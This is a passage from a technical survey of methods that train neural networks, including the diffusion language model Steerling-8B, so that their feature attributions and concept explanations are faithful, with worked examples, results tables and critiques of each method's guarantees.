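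The proof leaves out sets that combine a marked feature with an added one. Including them makes $Q$ larger but preserves the factor $\lambda$. A bigger limitation is that the result assumes a fixed $\gamma$, but smoothing can shrink $\gamma$ too. Suppose "turtle" and "reef" are tied on a blank picture, and each visible patch adds a fixed amount to the lead of one or the other. Smoothing with $\lambda = 0.5$ halves both the lead and every change to it, so the same additions change the label as before. The case for mild smoothing therefore rests mainly on the experiments.

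### Merlin, Morgana and Arthur

A stable attribution may still mark features that say nothing about the label. Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers*, aim to guarantee that the features are informative. They borrow the idea of an interactive proof from complexity theory, in which a verifier questions a prover that it can't trust. Their system has three parts:

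- **Merlin** sees the whole input and selects features that should lead to the correct class.
- **Morgana** sees the same input and selects features that should lead to the wrong class.
- **Arthur** is a classifier that receives one of these selections, without being told which, and either names a class or answers "don't know".

Training rewards Arthur for naming the correct class from Merlin's features, and for either naming it or abstaining on Morgana's. If $p$ and $\hat p$ are Arthur's probabilities for the two selections, the loss for an input of class $c$ is

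$$L = -(1-\gamma)\log p_c - \gamma \log\big(\hat p_c + \hat p_{\text{don't know}}\big),$$

where $\gamma$ here sets the importance of resisting Morgana.

Completeness is the share of test inputs for which Arthur names the correct class from Merlin's features. Soundness is the share for which Morgana's features don't lead Arthur to the wrong class. Both matter because a classifier that always abstains has perfect soundness but zero completeness.

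### How the adversary counters encoding

Suppose every photograph of a boat or an island contains both sea and sky. Without Morgana, Merlin and Arthur could settle on a code in which sea means "boat" and sky means "island". Completeness would be perfect, although neither feature distinguishes the classes. Morgana can break this code by selecting the sky from a boat photograph, which makes Arthur answer "island". Training then pushes Arthur to abstain on sea and sky, so Merlin has to show the boat.

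The adversary also catches the case that the EVAL-X judge's accuracy did not reveal, where the label copies $x_1$ or $x_2$ depending on $x_3$. If Merlin shows only the copied feature, Arthur can always be right by repeating its value. But $x_1$ and $x_2$ differ for half of all inputs, and Morgana can show the other feature for those, so soundness falls to 50%. To bring both completeness and soundness to 100%, Merlin has to reveal $x_3$ whenever $x_1$ and $x_2$ differ.

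Wäldchen and colleagues tried the defence on census records. They trained the system to accept only men, using one visible feature, and penalised Merlin for showing the person's sex. Without a soundness requirement, Merlin selected education for men and working hours for women, so the choice of feature gave away the sex. With the requirement and the same penalty, Merlin showed sex again. A larger penalty kept sex hidden, but accuracy dropped to 45%, so the system could no longer discriminate.

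### From two scores to a bound

The theorem turns completeness and soundness into a statement about precision. To find the precision of Merlin's selection from one input, take all the inputs that contain the same features with the same values, and find the share that belong to the same class. For two classes, with labels fully determined by the inputs, the average precision of Merlin's selections satisfies

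$$\text{precision} \ge C - \frac{t}{C + t/B}, \qquad t = \frac{\kappa\,(1-S)}{\alpha}.$$

Here $C$ is the completeness and $S$ is the soundness, each measured on the class where it is worse. $B$ is the ratio of the larger class to the smaller. The constant $\alpha$ compares Morgana's success at finding convincing features with Merlin's, and $\kappa$ measures an awkward kind of correlation in the data.

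With 95% completeness, 98% soundness, balanced classes and $\kappa = \alpha = 1$, average precision is at least 92.9%. Identifying an input's class takes one bit, and the features supply at least 0.63 bits on average. If $\kappa$ is 10 and the other values stay the same, these lower bounds fall to 77.6% and 0.23 bits.

Wäldchen and colleagues illustrate $\kappa$ with 14 pictures in two classes. In one class, six pictures each show a different fish and a seventh shows six fruits. In the other, six pictures each show a different one of those fruits and a seventh shows all six fish. Each fish and each fruit appears once in each class, so its precision is 50% and it is useless on its own for telling the classes apart. Merlin and Arthur can still use fish as the sign of the first class and fruit as the sign of the second. This fails only for the two pictures with six objects, which are also the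 only ones where Morgana can succeed, so completeness and soundness are both 86%. Here $\kappa$ is 6, and the theorem guarantees only 36% precision, which is consistent with the actual 50%.

For real data, nobody can yet confirm that $\kappa$ is small. Wäldchen and colleagues prove that it can't exceed the number of selections Merlin can make from one input. That number is manageable if Merlin may only choose a square of fixed size, but it grows exponentially if Merlin may choose any set of pixels. They conjecture that Merlin would struggle to find and exploit a bad set of features even if one existed.

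The other constant, $\alpha$, describes the adversary's strength. High soundness could mean that misleading features don't exist, or that Morgana was too weak to find them. For small tables, a computer can try every selection, since there are only 3,432 ways to choose seven of 14 features. For photographs, Morgana has to be another neural network or a search algorithm. An auditor could use their own Morgana, but it would need to be about as powerful as the Merlin it was testing.

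On MNIST, restricted to two digits at a time, they could check the bound by counting. One selection from a 4, for example, appeared in 13 images, all of them 4s. The lower bound, calculated assuming moderate $\kappa$ and $\alpha$, always stayed below the measured precision, and it was close for large masks but loose for small ones.

The theorem depends on held-out test scores and on two constants that are hard to measure, and it describes an average. If average precision is at least 92.9%, then at least 72% of inputs have a selection with a precision of 75% or more, but the theorem doesn't show which inputs those are, so it doesn't certify any particular explanation.

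### The Neural Concept Verifier

Selections of pixels are hard to optimise for large photographs and hard for people to read. *Neural Concept Verifier* (Turan, Asadulla and colleagues, 2026) plays the game with concepts instead of pixels. For photographs, CLIP, a model trained on captioned images, scores how well each of 10,000 words or phrases matches the picture. Merlin and Morgana each select 32 of these scores, and Arthur classifies the picture from them alone.

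They compared this with a version that selects pixels, on ImageNet, on small photographs in 100 classes (CIFAR-100) and on photographs sorted by logical rules (COCOLogic):

| Dataset | Ordinary ResNet-50, accuracy | Pixels, completeness and soundness | Concepts, completeness and soundness |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 81.5% | 15.3%, 96.3% | 83.3%, 99.99% |
| ImageNet | 76.0% | 35.1%, 99.7% | 67.0%, 99.9% |
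| COCOLogic | 65.8% | 42.6%, 97.7% | 75.4%, 97.9% |

Concepts clearly make the game workable at this scale, but the comparison somewhat overstates their advantage. The pixel version used a smaller network and could show only 32 pixels of each CIFAR-100 picture, while the concept version benefits from what CLIP learned from its captions. Non-linear classifiers that used a sparser set of CLIP concepts, without an adversary, reached 79.3%, 69.0% and 70.1%.

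The information bound is much weaker here than you would expect from the scores. Turan and colleagues apply the two-class theorem to each class in turn, as "this class or any other". With 1,000 equally common classes, guessing "any other" is right 99.9% of the time without any evidence, so the bound is informative only if it guarantees precision above 99.9%. That requires completeness for the class to be at least 99.9% too. Completeness averaged 67% on ImageNet, so for a typical class the bound guarantees no information, even with perfect soundness and the most favourable constants. The bound is more promising on CLEVR-Hans3, a set of computer-generated scenes in three classes, where the threshold is about 67% and the system reached 98.9% completeness and 100% soundness.

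The constants are no easier to establish for concepts. Turan and colleagues argue that $\kappa$ is at most the number of concepts shown. But the earlier proof counts every selection Merlin could make, and there are more than $10^{92}$ ways to choose 32 concepts from 10,000. They also argue that $\alpha$ is reasonable because Merlin and Morgana have the same architecture. Precision can't be estimated by counting either, because two photographs almost never have exactly the same CLIP scores. Turan and colleagues accept most of these limits. They treat the theory as motivation for the design and don't claim a numerical certificate for their experiments.

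The adversary also can't expose a shortcut that holds throughout the training data, because it needs some examples in which the shortcut points to the wrong class. In one version of CLEVR-Hans3, certain colours and materials predicted the class during training but not in the final test. When every training picture had the shortcut, accuracy in the final test fell by 5.2 points with the adversary and 3.7 points for a similar classifier without it. When 5% of the training pictures lacked the shortcut, accuracy fell by 0.7 points with the adversary and 2.3 without it.

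### Questions outside the certificates

Multiplicative smoothing doesn't establish that the model used the features marked by a certified attribution, though a user might expect it to. Its limit on how many patches can be hidden from the complete picture depends only on the classifier and the picture, so it is the same for every attribution, including a random one. Its limit on how many patches can be added does depend on the marked features, but any selection with a large enough gap will pass. Marking the whole picture is always stable, and so is marking nothing if the classifier confidently gives the same label to a blank image.

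A certificate also doesn't ensure that the features are the ones a person needs. The census experiment worked only after Wäldchen and colleagues removed marital status and family relationship from the records. When they left these in, Merlin could use them to convey a person's sex without showing it. Such evidence passes the test because it is informative, but an investigator looking for sex discrimination would have to recognise that "husband" reveals a person's sex. A rejected loan applicant might receive a certificate showing that income and payment history are enough to keep the rejection in place. But the certificate only covers hiding or revealing the applicant's actual details, so it doesn't show whether a higher income would change the decision.

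The certificate doesn't show how the model uses the marked features. If a mask shows a camel's hump and some sand, the certificate is the same whether the classifier relies on the hump, the sand or the combination. In a Merlin-Arthur system, Arthur decides from the selected features alone, but Arthur is a neural network, and the certificate doesn't describe the calculation inside it. When the features are concepts, the certificate also leaves unexplained how CLIP computes each score from the whole picture. The score for "desert" may be high because of the camel, so hiding the score for "camel" doesn't necessarily hide the camel from Arthur.

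## Other attribution methods built into training

Erasure masks and stability certificates both test an attribution by hiding parts of the input. With other kinds of attribution, developers can likewise choose a method, work out when it would be right, and train the model to meet that condition. A gradient, for example, approximates the effect of a large change in a feature well only if the network is nearly linear around the input, which ordinary training doesn't ensure. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) traces noisy attributions to excess curvature left by training and reweights the gradients to compensate. Developers can also train the network to have less curvature.

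### Training for cleaner gradients

Ismail, Feizi and Corrada Bravo (2021), in *Improving Deep Learning Interpretability by Saliency Guided Training*, start from the condition that irrelevant features should have gradients close to zero. Their procedure repeats three steps for each batch of training data:

1. Compute the gradient of the output with respect to every feature.
2. Replace a fixed number of the features with the lowest gradients. Images and time series get random values from the feature's range. Text gets a copy of the previous high-gradient word.
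3. Run the network on the altered input $\tilde{x}$ as well, and adjust the weights to reduce

$$\mathcal{L} = \text{CE}(f(x), y) + \lambda\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(f(x) \,\|\, f(\tilde{x})\big).$$

The first term penalises wrong labels. The second is zero when the network gives the same probabilities for both inputs, and grows as the probabilities diverge. The procedure resembles DiET, but the masks come from a single gradient calculation instead of a search, and the final explanation is a gradient map.

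The table shows erasure scores for a recurrent text network, before and after the change in training. High comprehensiveness and low sufficiency are better.

| Task | Gradient, comprehensiveness | Gradient, sufficiency | Integrated Gradients, comprehensiveness | Integrated Gradients, sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 0.200 to 0.240 | 0.042 to 0.013 | 0.265 to 0.306 | 0.054 to 0.002 |
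| Checking claims | 0.007 to 0.008 | 0.012 to 0.011 | 0.008 to 0.009 | 0.005 to 0.004 |
| Sentence pairs | 0.117 to 0.126 | 0.420 to 0.387 | 0.099 to 0.104 | 0.461 to 0.419 |

Only the film reviews show a large gain. The better sufficiency scores are also weak evidence, because the loss trains the network to keep its output when low-gradient words are removed. On MNIST, Ismail and colleagues could remove pixels by painting them black like the background. Filling them with the average colour gave a different accuracy curve, and so did ROAR, so they concluded that erasure tests may be unreliable unless the tester knows what an uninformative value looks like.

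They did know which features were informative in artificial time series, because they had planted them. With a convolutional network, the gradient's precision at finding those features, measured as its margin over a random ranking, rose from 0.106 to 0.168. With a Transformer, it fell from −0.054 to −0.062, so the gradient was worse than random both before and after.

A feature can also be relevant despite having a low gradient. For example, a camel's hump might make the network so confident that a slightly fainter hump would barely change its output. The hump's gradient is then close to zero, so the procedure may replace the hump with noise and train the network to predict "camel" without it. As with DiET, training could then change the network to match the explanation.

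### Changes away from the data

A gradient can also mislead by describing changes that take an input off the data manifold, the part of the input space that real data occupy. The networks with manipulated gradients exploited this. Srinivas and colleagues call a model off-manifold robust if noise that points away from the data changes its output much less than noise in general does. For very small noise, the change in output is the gradient multiplied by the noise, so

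$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\,\big(f(x+u_{\text{off}})-f(x)\big)^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\big(f(x+u)-f(x)\big)^2} \approx \frac{\|\nabla_{\text{off}} f(x)\|^2}{\|\nabla f(x)\|^2},$$

where $u$ is random noise and the subscript marks the part that points away from the data. The right-hand side is the share of the gradient's squared length that points away from the data. A network therefore ignores small unrealistic changes exactly when its gradient points along realistic ones.

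In the earlier example of a bank that hides its use of gender behind income and taxes, the share of the gradient's squared length that points away from the data rises from about 0.2% for the honest score to over 99.9999% after the manipulation. Keeping only the part of the manipulated gradient that points along the data makes gender dominate again, with weights of 0.9 on gender, 0.09 on income and 0.03 on taxes.

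Networks trained to resist noise tend to have this property even though their training treats all directions alike. Srinivas and colleagues consider a penalty on the gradient's squared length, which is the sum of an on-manifold part and an off-manifold part. Shrinking the on-manifold part makes it harder for the network to tell the classes apart, while shrinking the off-manifold part doesn't reduce accuracy, so a moderate penalty should mainly remove the off-manifold part. They don't prove this rigorously, but networks trained on CIFAR-10 behaved this way under three kinds of robust training. As the penalty grew, the networks first became less sensitive to off-manifold noise, while their sensitivity to on-manifold noise stayed roughly constant. With still stronger penalties, sensitivity to both kinds of noise fell, and accuracy fell sharply too.

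The team judged the gradient maps by their visual similarity to the gradients of an image generator. The maps came closest at intermediate levels of robustness. Visual similarity is nearer to plausibility than to faithfulness, because a map can score well by looking like the data, even if it doesn't show which parts the classifier used. In a more direct test, the team added an uninformative letter "A" to MNIST digits as a distractor. An ordinary network was less sensitive to noise on the letter than on the digit, and the difference was much larger for a robust network.

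### Penalising the error of a linear explanation

A linear fit like LIME's is right, in its own terms, if it accurately predicts the network's outputs near the input. Plumb, Perer and colleagues (2019), in *Regularizing Black-box Models for Improved Interpretability*, add the error of such a fit to the training loss, in a method called ExpO:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[\mathcal{L}(f, x_i, y_i) + \gamma \min_{\beta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim N(x_i)}\big(f(x') - \beta^{\top}x'\big)^2\Big].$$

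For each training example, ExpO draws random points from a neighbourhood $N(x_i)$, runs the network on them, fits the coefficients $\beta$ by least squares and penalises the remaining error. If there are fewer points than features, the fit is perfect and the penalty is zero, so the number of points must grow with the number of features, and the computation grows quickly. A version that needs less computation changes one randomly chosen feature at a time.

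On seven regression datasets, LIME's error near held-out inputs fell by 28% to 97%, while the networks' own prediction errors stayed about the same or fell. On records used to predict deaths in hospital, LIME's error for one of the two outputs fell from 0.182 to 0.051. Standard penalties on the size of the weights had little effect on LIME's errors, so making a network generally simpler isn't enough to reduce them.

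Plumb and colleagues also tested whether people could use the explanations. Participants had to raise a network's predicted house price to a target by changing one unnamed feature at a time, using an explanation that showed how much each change should help. The 54 participants in the final analysis needed an average of 8.00 steps with the ExpO network and 11.45 with an ordinary one. Of these, 28 found the ExpO network's explanations more useful, 11 favored the ordinary network's, and 15 had no preference. A simple program that followed only the explanations also finished sooner with ExpO. This is unusually direct evidence of a practical benefit, though the task rewards explanations that predict the effect of a change, which is what ExpO trains for.

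The nearby points used by ExpO don't have to be realistic. The bank's manipulated score is linear, so a linear explanation reproduces it perfectly and the ExpO penalty is zero. In that explanation, gender looks negligible beside income and taxes. The explanation correctly predicts what would happen if income changed and taxes didn't, but this never happens to a real applicant. The model would fail a test of off-manifold robustness despite having no ExpO penalty.

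### B-cos networks

An architecture can also supply the explanation. An ordinary unit in a neural network multiplies its inputs $x$ by weights $w$ and adds up the results, which gives $\|w\|\,\|x\| \cos\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle between them. Böhle, Fritz and Schiele (2022), in *B-cos Networks*, scale the weights to length 1 and raise the cosine to a power $B$, while keeping its sign:

$$\text{B-cos}(x; w) = \|x\|\,|\cos\theta|^{B}\,\text{sgn}(\cos\theta) = |\cos\theta|^{B-1}\, \hat{w}^{\top}x.$$

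With $B = 2$, a cosine of 0.9 becomes 0.81, and a cosine of 0.3 becomes 0.09. A unit can therefore respond strongly only when the input closely matches its weights, and training for confident predictions pushes the weights to resemble patterns in the data.

The right-hand form is a weighted sum of the inputs, with weights that depend on the input. Stacking such layers gives another weighted sum, so the whole network reduces to $f(x) = W(x)\,x$. Each pixel's contribution is its value times its weight, and the contributions add up exactly to the output. An exact explanation isn't necessarily informative. Ordinary ReLU networks have similar exact summaries, but *B-cos GNNs* (2026), which extends the design to graphs, notes that the weights in those summaries generally don't show what input pattern the network matched. *B-cos LM* (2025) converts pre-trained language models to the B-cos design.

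Böhle and colleagues tested the contributions on grids of nine photographs from different classes. For each class, they measured how much of the positive attribution fell on the right photograph. The built-in explanations scored close to the maximum on all four ImageNet architectures, but training and use took up to 60% more time. The test only checks which photograph an explanation marks, so a map of the sand around a camel would score as well as a map of its hump.

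The contributions also don't predict what happens when a feature is removed, because the weights $W(x)$ change with the input. Take one unit with $B = 2$, weights $(0.6, 0.8)$ and input $(3, 4)$. The input points in the same direction as the weights, so the output is 5. Three reasonable attributions give different numbers:

| | First feature | Second feature | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| B-cos contribution | 1.80 | 3.20 | 5.00 |
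| Fall in output when the feature becomes 0 | 2.44 | 3.92 | 6.36 |
| Shapley value, with 0 for an absent feature | 1.76 | 3.24 | 5.00 |

### Networks that produce Shapley values

Shapley values average a feature's effect over all combinations of the other features, and the number of combinations doubles with each added feature. Some architectures avoid this growth in computation. *HarsanyiNet* (2023) uses internal units that each represent a group of features acting together, and obtains exact Shapley values in one run by dividing each group's contribution equally among its members. In *Shapley Explanation Networks* (2021), Wang, Wang and Inouye build networks from modules that compute Shapley values. They prove that the values are exact for the shallow version, while the deep version keeps only two of the defining properties of Shapley values, namely that they sum to the correct total and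 that features with no effect get zero.

Alkhatib, Bresson and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction via Shapley Value Regression*, leave the architecture mostly free and use the loss instead. Their network, ViaSHAP, gives every feature a score $\phi_i(x)$, and its prediction $F(x)$ is the sum of the scores. Many sets of scores have the same sum, so training must also select the Shapley values. It adds to the prediction loss a multiple of

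$$\mathbb{E}_{S}\Big[\Big(F(x^{S}) - F(0) - \sum_{i \in S}\phi_i(x)\Big)^2\Big],$$

where $S$ is a random set of features and $x^S$ keeps those features while setting the rest to a baseline. The scores of the kept features should predict the network's output when it sees only those features. With the right probabilities for the sets, the scores that minimise this loss for a given prediction function are its exact Shapley values.

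That guarantee applies to a perfectly optimized network, so Alkhatib and colleagues compared the scores from trained ViaSHAP networks with those from KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values by sampling. The two sets of scores were generally very similar across 25 tabular datasets. KernelSHAP's first estimates differed markedly from ViaSHAP's scores but moved closer to them as it took more samples. ViaSHAP's scores were also more accurate than those of FastSHAP, which trains a separate network to explain an existing one.

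When features interact, the loss favours functions in which they act separately. Suppose the output is 1 if two features are both present and 0 otherwise. Each feature's Shapley value is 0.5, so when only one is present the score predicts 0.5, but the network outputs 0. Even exact Shapley values leave an error of 0.25, which training can reduce only by weakening the interaction. This effect seems mild in practice. Giving the loss more weight made the Shapley values more accurate without hurting predictions, until the weight became about 200 times as large.

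Even exact Shapley values depend on the baseline, just as erasure masks depend on the fill. They are also suited to only one kind of question. In the earlier film-review example, the exact Shapley value of "good" was 0.3, even though the model used "nice" and ignored "good". Alkhatib and colleagues warn that accurate Shapley values may fail to capture causal reasoning and can mislead people.

### Training attention on several criteria

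If each method has a blind spot, a developer might try to train for several criteria together. Xie, Vosoughi and Hassanpour (2024), in *IvRA*, do this with a language model's attention weights. Their model learns how much each attention layer, head and feature should count, and combines them into one score per word. Four losses then adjust these scores and the model:

- **Simulatability:** a second model, trained with the help of the explanations, should be able to predict the first model's answers.
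- **Comprehensiveness:** removing the highest-scoring words should make the model do worse.
- **Sufficiency:** those words alone should preserve its performance.
- **Consistency:** inputs that the model represents similarly should have similar explanations.

When trained for one criterion at a time, the method usually beat the alternatives on that criterion. On film reviews, its best sufficiency score (lower is better) was 0.040, compared with 0.131 for LIME, and its best comprehensiveness score (higher is better) was 0.323, compared with 0.148 for Integrated Gradients. However, the training optimised these same measures. The comprehensiveness loss rewards the model for doing badly when marked words are missing, and a model could do this by detecting that words are missing, much like Hsia and colleagues' detector.

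Every combination of the losses did worse on each criterion than training for that criterion alone. Consistency conflicted most with the others, while simulatability and sufficiency were the most compatible, perhaps because short explanations help with both. The choice of how to normalise attention also involved a conflict, since giving every word some weight did better on comprehensiveness on all three datasets, while setting many weights to zero did better on sufficiency. Xie and colleagues conclude that satisfying one criterion may not satisfy the others.

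### Does training for one method help another?

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues, 2023) trains networks to make attribution methods agree. Its loss rewards a network when plain gradients and Integrated Gradients give correlated scores. The paper tests small networks on three tabular datasets and measures agreement as the share of feature pairs for which two methods rank the same feature higher. On Californian housing data, agreement between plain gradients and Integrated Gradients rose from 87% to 96% on new inputs. Agreement between SmoothGrad and LIME, neither of which appeared in the loss, rose from 56% to 79%.

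Two methods could agree by becoming equally uninformative, so the team added random features that couldn't help predict the label. On electricity data, LIME put at least one random feature in its top five for 11.8% of inputs with ordinary training and 9.1% with the new loss. The largest improvement was for SmoothGrad on bank marketing data, where the rate fell from 43.1% to less than 1%. By this test, the explanations had not become uninformative, but the test can't show that they rank the useful features correctly.

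Schwarzschild and colleagues found that the loss made their networks more nearly linear, but this seems to explain little of the wider agreement. When they made networks similarly linear with weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, agreement barely improved. Linearity was a plausible explanation because several attribution methods rely on it. GradientSHAP, for example, assumes roughly linear behaviour between the baseline and the input, according to *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026).

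Attribution methods can disagree even when the model is perfectly linear. Suppose a linear model has weights of 1 and 2, and an input's two features are 10 and 1 above their averages. The gradient is just the weights, so it ranks the second feature higher. SHAP, assuming independent features, multiplies each weight by the feature's distance from its average, which gives 10 and 2, so it ranks the first feature higher. Both rankings are correct, because the gradient measures how much the output changes per unit change in each feature, while SHAP measures how much each feature moves this output away from the average output.

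Training for one method can also leave a closely related method unreliable. The function $x + 0.1\sin(50x)$ stays close to a straight line of slope 1, so a linear fit over a wide range has a small error, but its gradient swings between −4 and 6. A model can therefore have a low ExpO penalty even if its gradients vary widely between nearby points.

Gains are more likely to transfer between attribution methods that measure similar things. ExpO was designed around fits like LIME's, but it also helped MAPLE, which makes linear fits in neighbourhoods that it learns from the data. MAPLE's error fell by between 22% and more than 99% on the six datasets where Plumb and colleagues tested it. Saliency guided training uses only plain gradients to choose what to replace, but it also improved Integrated Gradients' scores on film reviews. But for the Transformer on the artificial time series, the same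 training reduced GradientSHAP's lead over random in precision from 0.069 to 0.023.

Some training can make an explanation method less reliable. SmoothGrad averages gradients over noisy copies of an image. *Sampling Matters in Explanations* (2025) found that SmoothGrad can fail on networks trained with altered images, because these networks learn to ignore the added noise.

The benefits of B-cos training transfer little to other explanation methods or tests. When Böhle and colleagues applied standard explanation methods to B-cos networks, all of them scored below the built-in contributions on the grid test. On the erasure test, those contributions scored clearly below DiET's masks. A developer who expects an auditor to use the erasure test therefore has to train for it, even if the network already provides an exact explanation.

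## Language models trained to be explained

Most of the training methods described so far produced classifiers or other small networks. Steerling-8B, an eight-billion-parameter language model from the company Guide Labs, appears to be the largest model built on the same principle. For a passage it writes, it can also list the prompt words that mattered, the concepts that contributed and similar training texts. The similar texts come from a search, and the developers don't claim that these texts caused the output. The August 2026 paper on the model, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, lists among its authors Andreas Madsen and Aya Abdelsalam Ismail, whose earlier work includes masked fine-tuning and saliency guided training. The developers ran the evaluation themselves.

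### Five conditions

The paper calls a model inherently interpretable with respect to a particular kind of attribution and a particular set of interventions, such as masking a word or switching off a concept. The training procedure has to produce models that meet five conditions, which include the paper's two conditions for faithfulness, agreement and validity:

1. Nativeness: the variables that receive scores are part of the computation that produces the output.
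2. Agreement: the scores predict how much an intervention will change the output, to within a tolerance $\xi$.
3. Validity: training has covered the altered inputs or internal states that the interventions create.
4. Interpretation: the description that people read matches what the variable encodes.
5. Coverage: the scored variables account for at least a fraction $\zeta$ of the prediction, and the model reports the rest.

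The logit $\ell_y$ is the raw score a language model gives each possible token $y$ before it turns the scores into probabilities. The change in the logit that the attribution predicts, $\hat\Delta\ell_y$, agrees with the actual change, $\Delta\ell_y$, if $|\Delta\ell_y - \hat\Delta\ell_y| \le \xi$.

The training recipe has four parts, and the paper lists what goes wrong without each:

| Part removed | Conditions that fail | Result |
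|---|---|---|
| Concept labels in the training data | Interpretation | The model has no reason to organise itself around ideas people recognise |
| The concept layer | Nativeness, agreement | Nobody can compute a concept's contribution from the model's own calculation |
| The trained absence baseline | Validity | Erased words create out-of-distribution inputs |
| The extra training losses | Coverage, interpretation | Predictions bypass the named concepts |

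This claim rests mostly on reasoning, but one small experiment supports it. During training, the developers sometimes replaced the model's guesses about which concepts were present with the correct labels. In small test models, the match between concepts and their names reached about 3.7 on a five-point scale when the developers kept doing this half the time, but stalled near 2.6 when they phased the labels out.

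The definition doesn't specify values for $\xi$ and $\zeta$. If $\xi$ is large enough and $\zeta$ is zero, the agreement and coverage conditions exclude nothing, so calling a model inherently interpretable means little without those values. The paper gives $\xi = 0$ for concepts, and its argument for input words relies on validity.

### A trained symbol for missing words

An ordinary language model learns to predict the next token and never sees a text with gaps. Steerling-8B is a masked diffusion model, which learns to fill gaps in. Training draws a masking rate $t$ between 0 and 1, replaces each token with a mask symbol with probability $t$, and asks the model to recover the originals:

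$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{i \in M} -\log p(x_i \mid x_t)\Big],$$

where $x_t$ is the masked text and $M$ is the set of masked positions. To write, the model starts with a block of 64 mask symbols and fills them in over many steps. It therefore learns from the beginning to read the symbol as "nothing is known here", whereas masked fine-tuning teaches this to a finished model.

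Instruction tuning could have undone some of that training. LLaDA, an earlier diffusion model whose recipe the Guide Labs team followed, was instruction-tuned with only its replies masked. The team also masked the user's prompts, so that its model would keep training on prompts with missing words.

The paper defines a word's importance as the fall in the logit when the mask symbol replaces it:

$$\alpha_i = \ell_y(x) - \ell_y(x_{\setminus i}).$$

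But Steerling-8B computes its scores with Integrated Gradients. It moves the word's embedding, the list of numbers that represents the word, in small steps from the embedding of the mask symbol to the real one, and averages the gradients along the way:

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S}\,(T_i - T_{\text{mask}})^{\top}\,\nabla_{T^{(s)}}\,\ell_y, \qquad T^{(s)} = T_{\text{mask}} + \tfrac{s}{S}\,(T_i - T_{\text{mask}}).$$

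Only the two ends of this path are states that occurred in the model's training, contrary to the paper's claim that the whole path stays within such states. In training, each position held either a word or the mask symbol, never a blend such as 40% of one and 60% of the other.

How much this matters depends on whether the words move one at a time or all together, which the formula leaves unclear. If one word moves while the others stay in place, the sum approaches $\alpha_i$ as the steps get smaller, because gradients along a path add up to the difference in output between its ends. Any odd behaviour in the middle cancels out, but a single run with the word masked would give the same answer with less computation. If all the words move together, as they usually do in Integrated Gradients, the ends determine only the total, and how it is divided among the words depends on the blends.

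Suppose a review contains "wonderful" and "superb", and the logit for "positive" is 2 if either word is visible and 0 if both are masked. Let $a$ and $b$ measure how far each word has moved from the mask (0) to its real embedding (1). Two models that fit this description are

$$f_1 = 2(a + b - ab), \qquad f_2 = f_1 + 6a(1-a)b.$$

The extra term in $f_2$ is zero whenever $a$ is 0 or 1, so the two models give the same output on every masked version of the review. When both words move together, Integrated Gradients gives them 1 point each in the first model, but 0 and 2 in the second. Masking either word alone changes neither model's output, so the paper's definition gives both words 0.

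Masking one word at a time avoids the blends and takes one extra run per word. In Madsen and colleagues' tests on RoBERTa, this method did better than gradients when it kept the sign of each effect. An erasure test could show whether this is also true of Steerling-8B, whose trained mask symbol would make the result easier to interpret. But the paper's four interpretability metrics all concern concepts, and none measures the accuracy of the input scores.

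### A prediction as a sum of concepts

The developers built their own list of concepts because no existing list was large enough. A language model tagged 44 million short passages, and the developers grouped the tags into 33,732 named concepts. They then trained a smaller model to label the whole training corpus, about 11 billion passages.

Before choosing a token, a language model summarises the text so far in a hidden state $h$, a list of 4,096 numbers in Steerling-8B. The concept layer splits this state into three parts:

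$$\bar h = \underbrace{\sum_i k_i K_i}_{\text{known concepts}} + \underbrace{\sum_j u_j U_j}_{\text{unknown concepts}} + \underbrace{\varepsilon}_{\text{residual}}.$$

Each known concept has a direction $K_i$ and an activation $k_i$ between 0 and 1. The 101,196 unknown concepts work the same way, but the model finds them without labels. The residual $\varepsilon$ is whatever remains of $h$. Each logit is a weighted sum of the numbers in $\bar h$, so it splits in the same way:

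$$\ell_y = \sum_i k_i\, K_i^{\top} W_y + \sum_j u_j\, U_j^{\top} W_y + \varepsilon^{\top} W_y,$$

where $W_y$ holds the output weights for token $y$. The final model uses at most 32 known and 128 unknown concepts at each position.

As a small example, let $h = (4, 3)$ and let the output weights for "goal" be $(1, 2)$. The logit is $4 \times 1 + 3 \times 2 = 10$, and it might divide as follows:

| Part | Activation times direction | Contribution to "goal" |
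|---|---|---|
| Football (known) | 0.9 × (2, 2) = (1.8, 1.8) | 5.4 |
| Weather (known) | 0.1 × (1, −1) = (0.1, −0.1) | −0.1 |
| An unknown concept | 0.8 × (2, 1) = (1.6, 0.8) | 3.2 |
| Residual | (0.5, 0.5) | 1.5 |
| Total | (4, 3) | 10.0 |

Switching off "football" while everything else stays fixed lowers the logit by exactly 5.4. In this sense the attribution has no error.

The sum would be just as exact with useless concepts, because the residual is defined as whatever makes the parts add up. If the direction for "football" were $(0, -3)$, its contribution would be −5.4, the residual would grow to $(2.3, 5.0)$ and contribute 12.3, and the total would still be 10. *Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures* (2026) draws the model step by step and shows it removing the concept information from the hidden state to get the residual, then adding the information back. These steps cancel,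 so $\bar h$ equals $h$, as the developers acknowledge in an appendix to their paper. In normal use the model would therefore give the same output without its concept layer. The concepts make a difference only when someone edits them and holds the residual fixed, which is a weak form of nativeness.

To make the split meaningful, the developers randomly deleted parts of the residual during training, at a rate of 10% in pretraining and 30% later, so that the model couldn't depend on it. An earlier announcement, Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B*, reports that removing the whole residual from the trained model made little difference on several benchmarks. This sufficiency test on the model's internal parts is better evidence for the concepts than the exact sum is. The developers kept the residual because small models trained without one performed worse.

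### Large residuals and hidden information

The paper measures coverage by adding the absolute values of the known, unknown and residual contributions and reporting the share that comes from known and unknown concepts. In the football example the share is 85%, and it falls to 41% with the useless direction, so the metric can reveal a large residual. But because it counts known and unknown concepts together, a model could score well using only concepts that have no verified name. The score can also be misleadingly high when concept contributions cancel each other out. If known concepts contributed 50, unknown ones −48 and the residual 8, the score would be 92%, even though the residual supplied 8 of the net 10 points.

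The table shows how the four metrics changed over three stages of training:

| Metric | Pretraining | Further training | Instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
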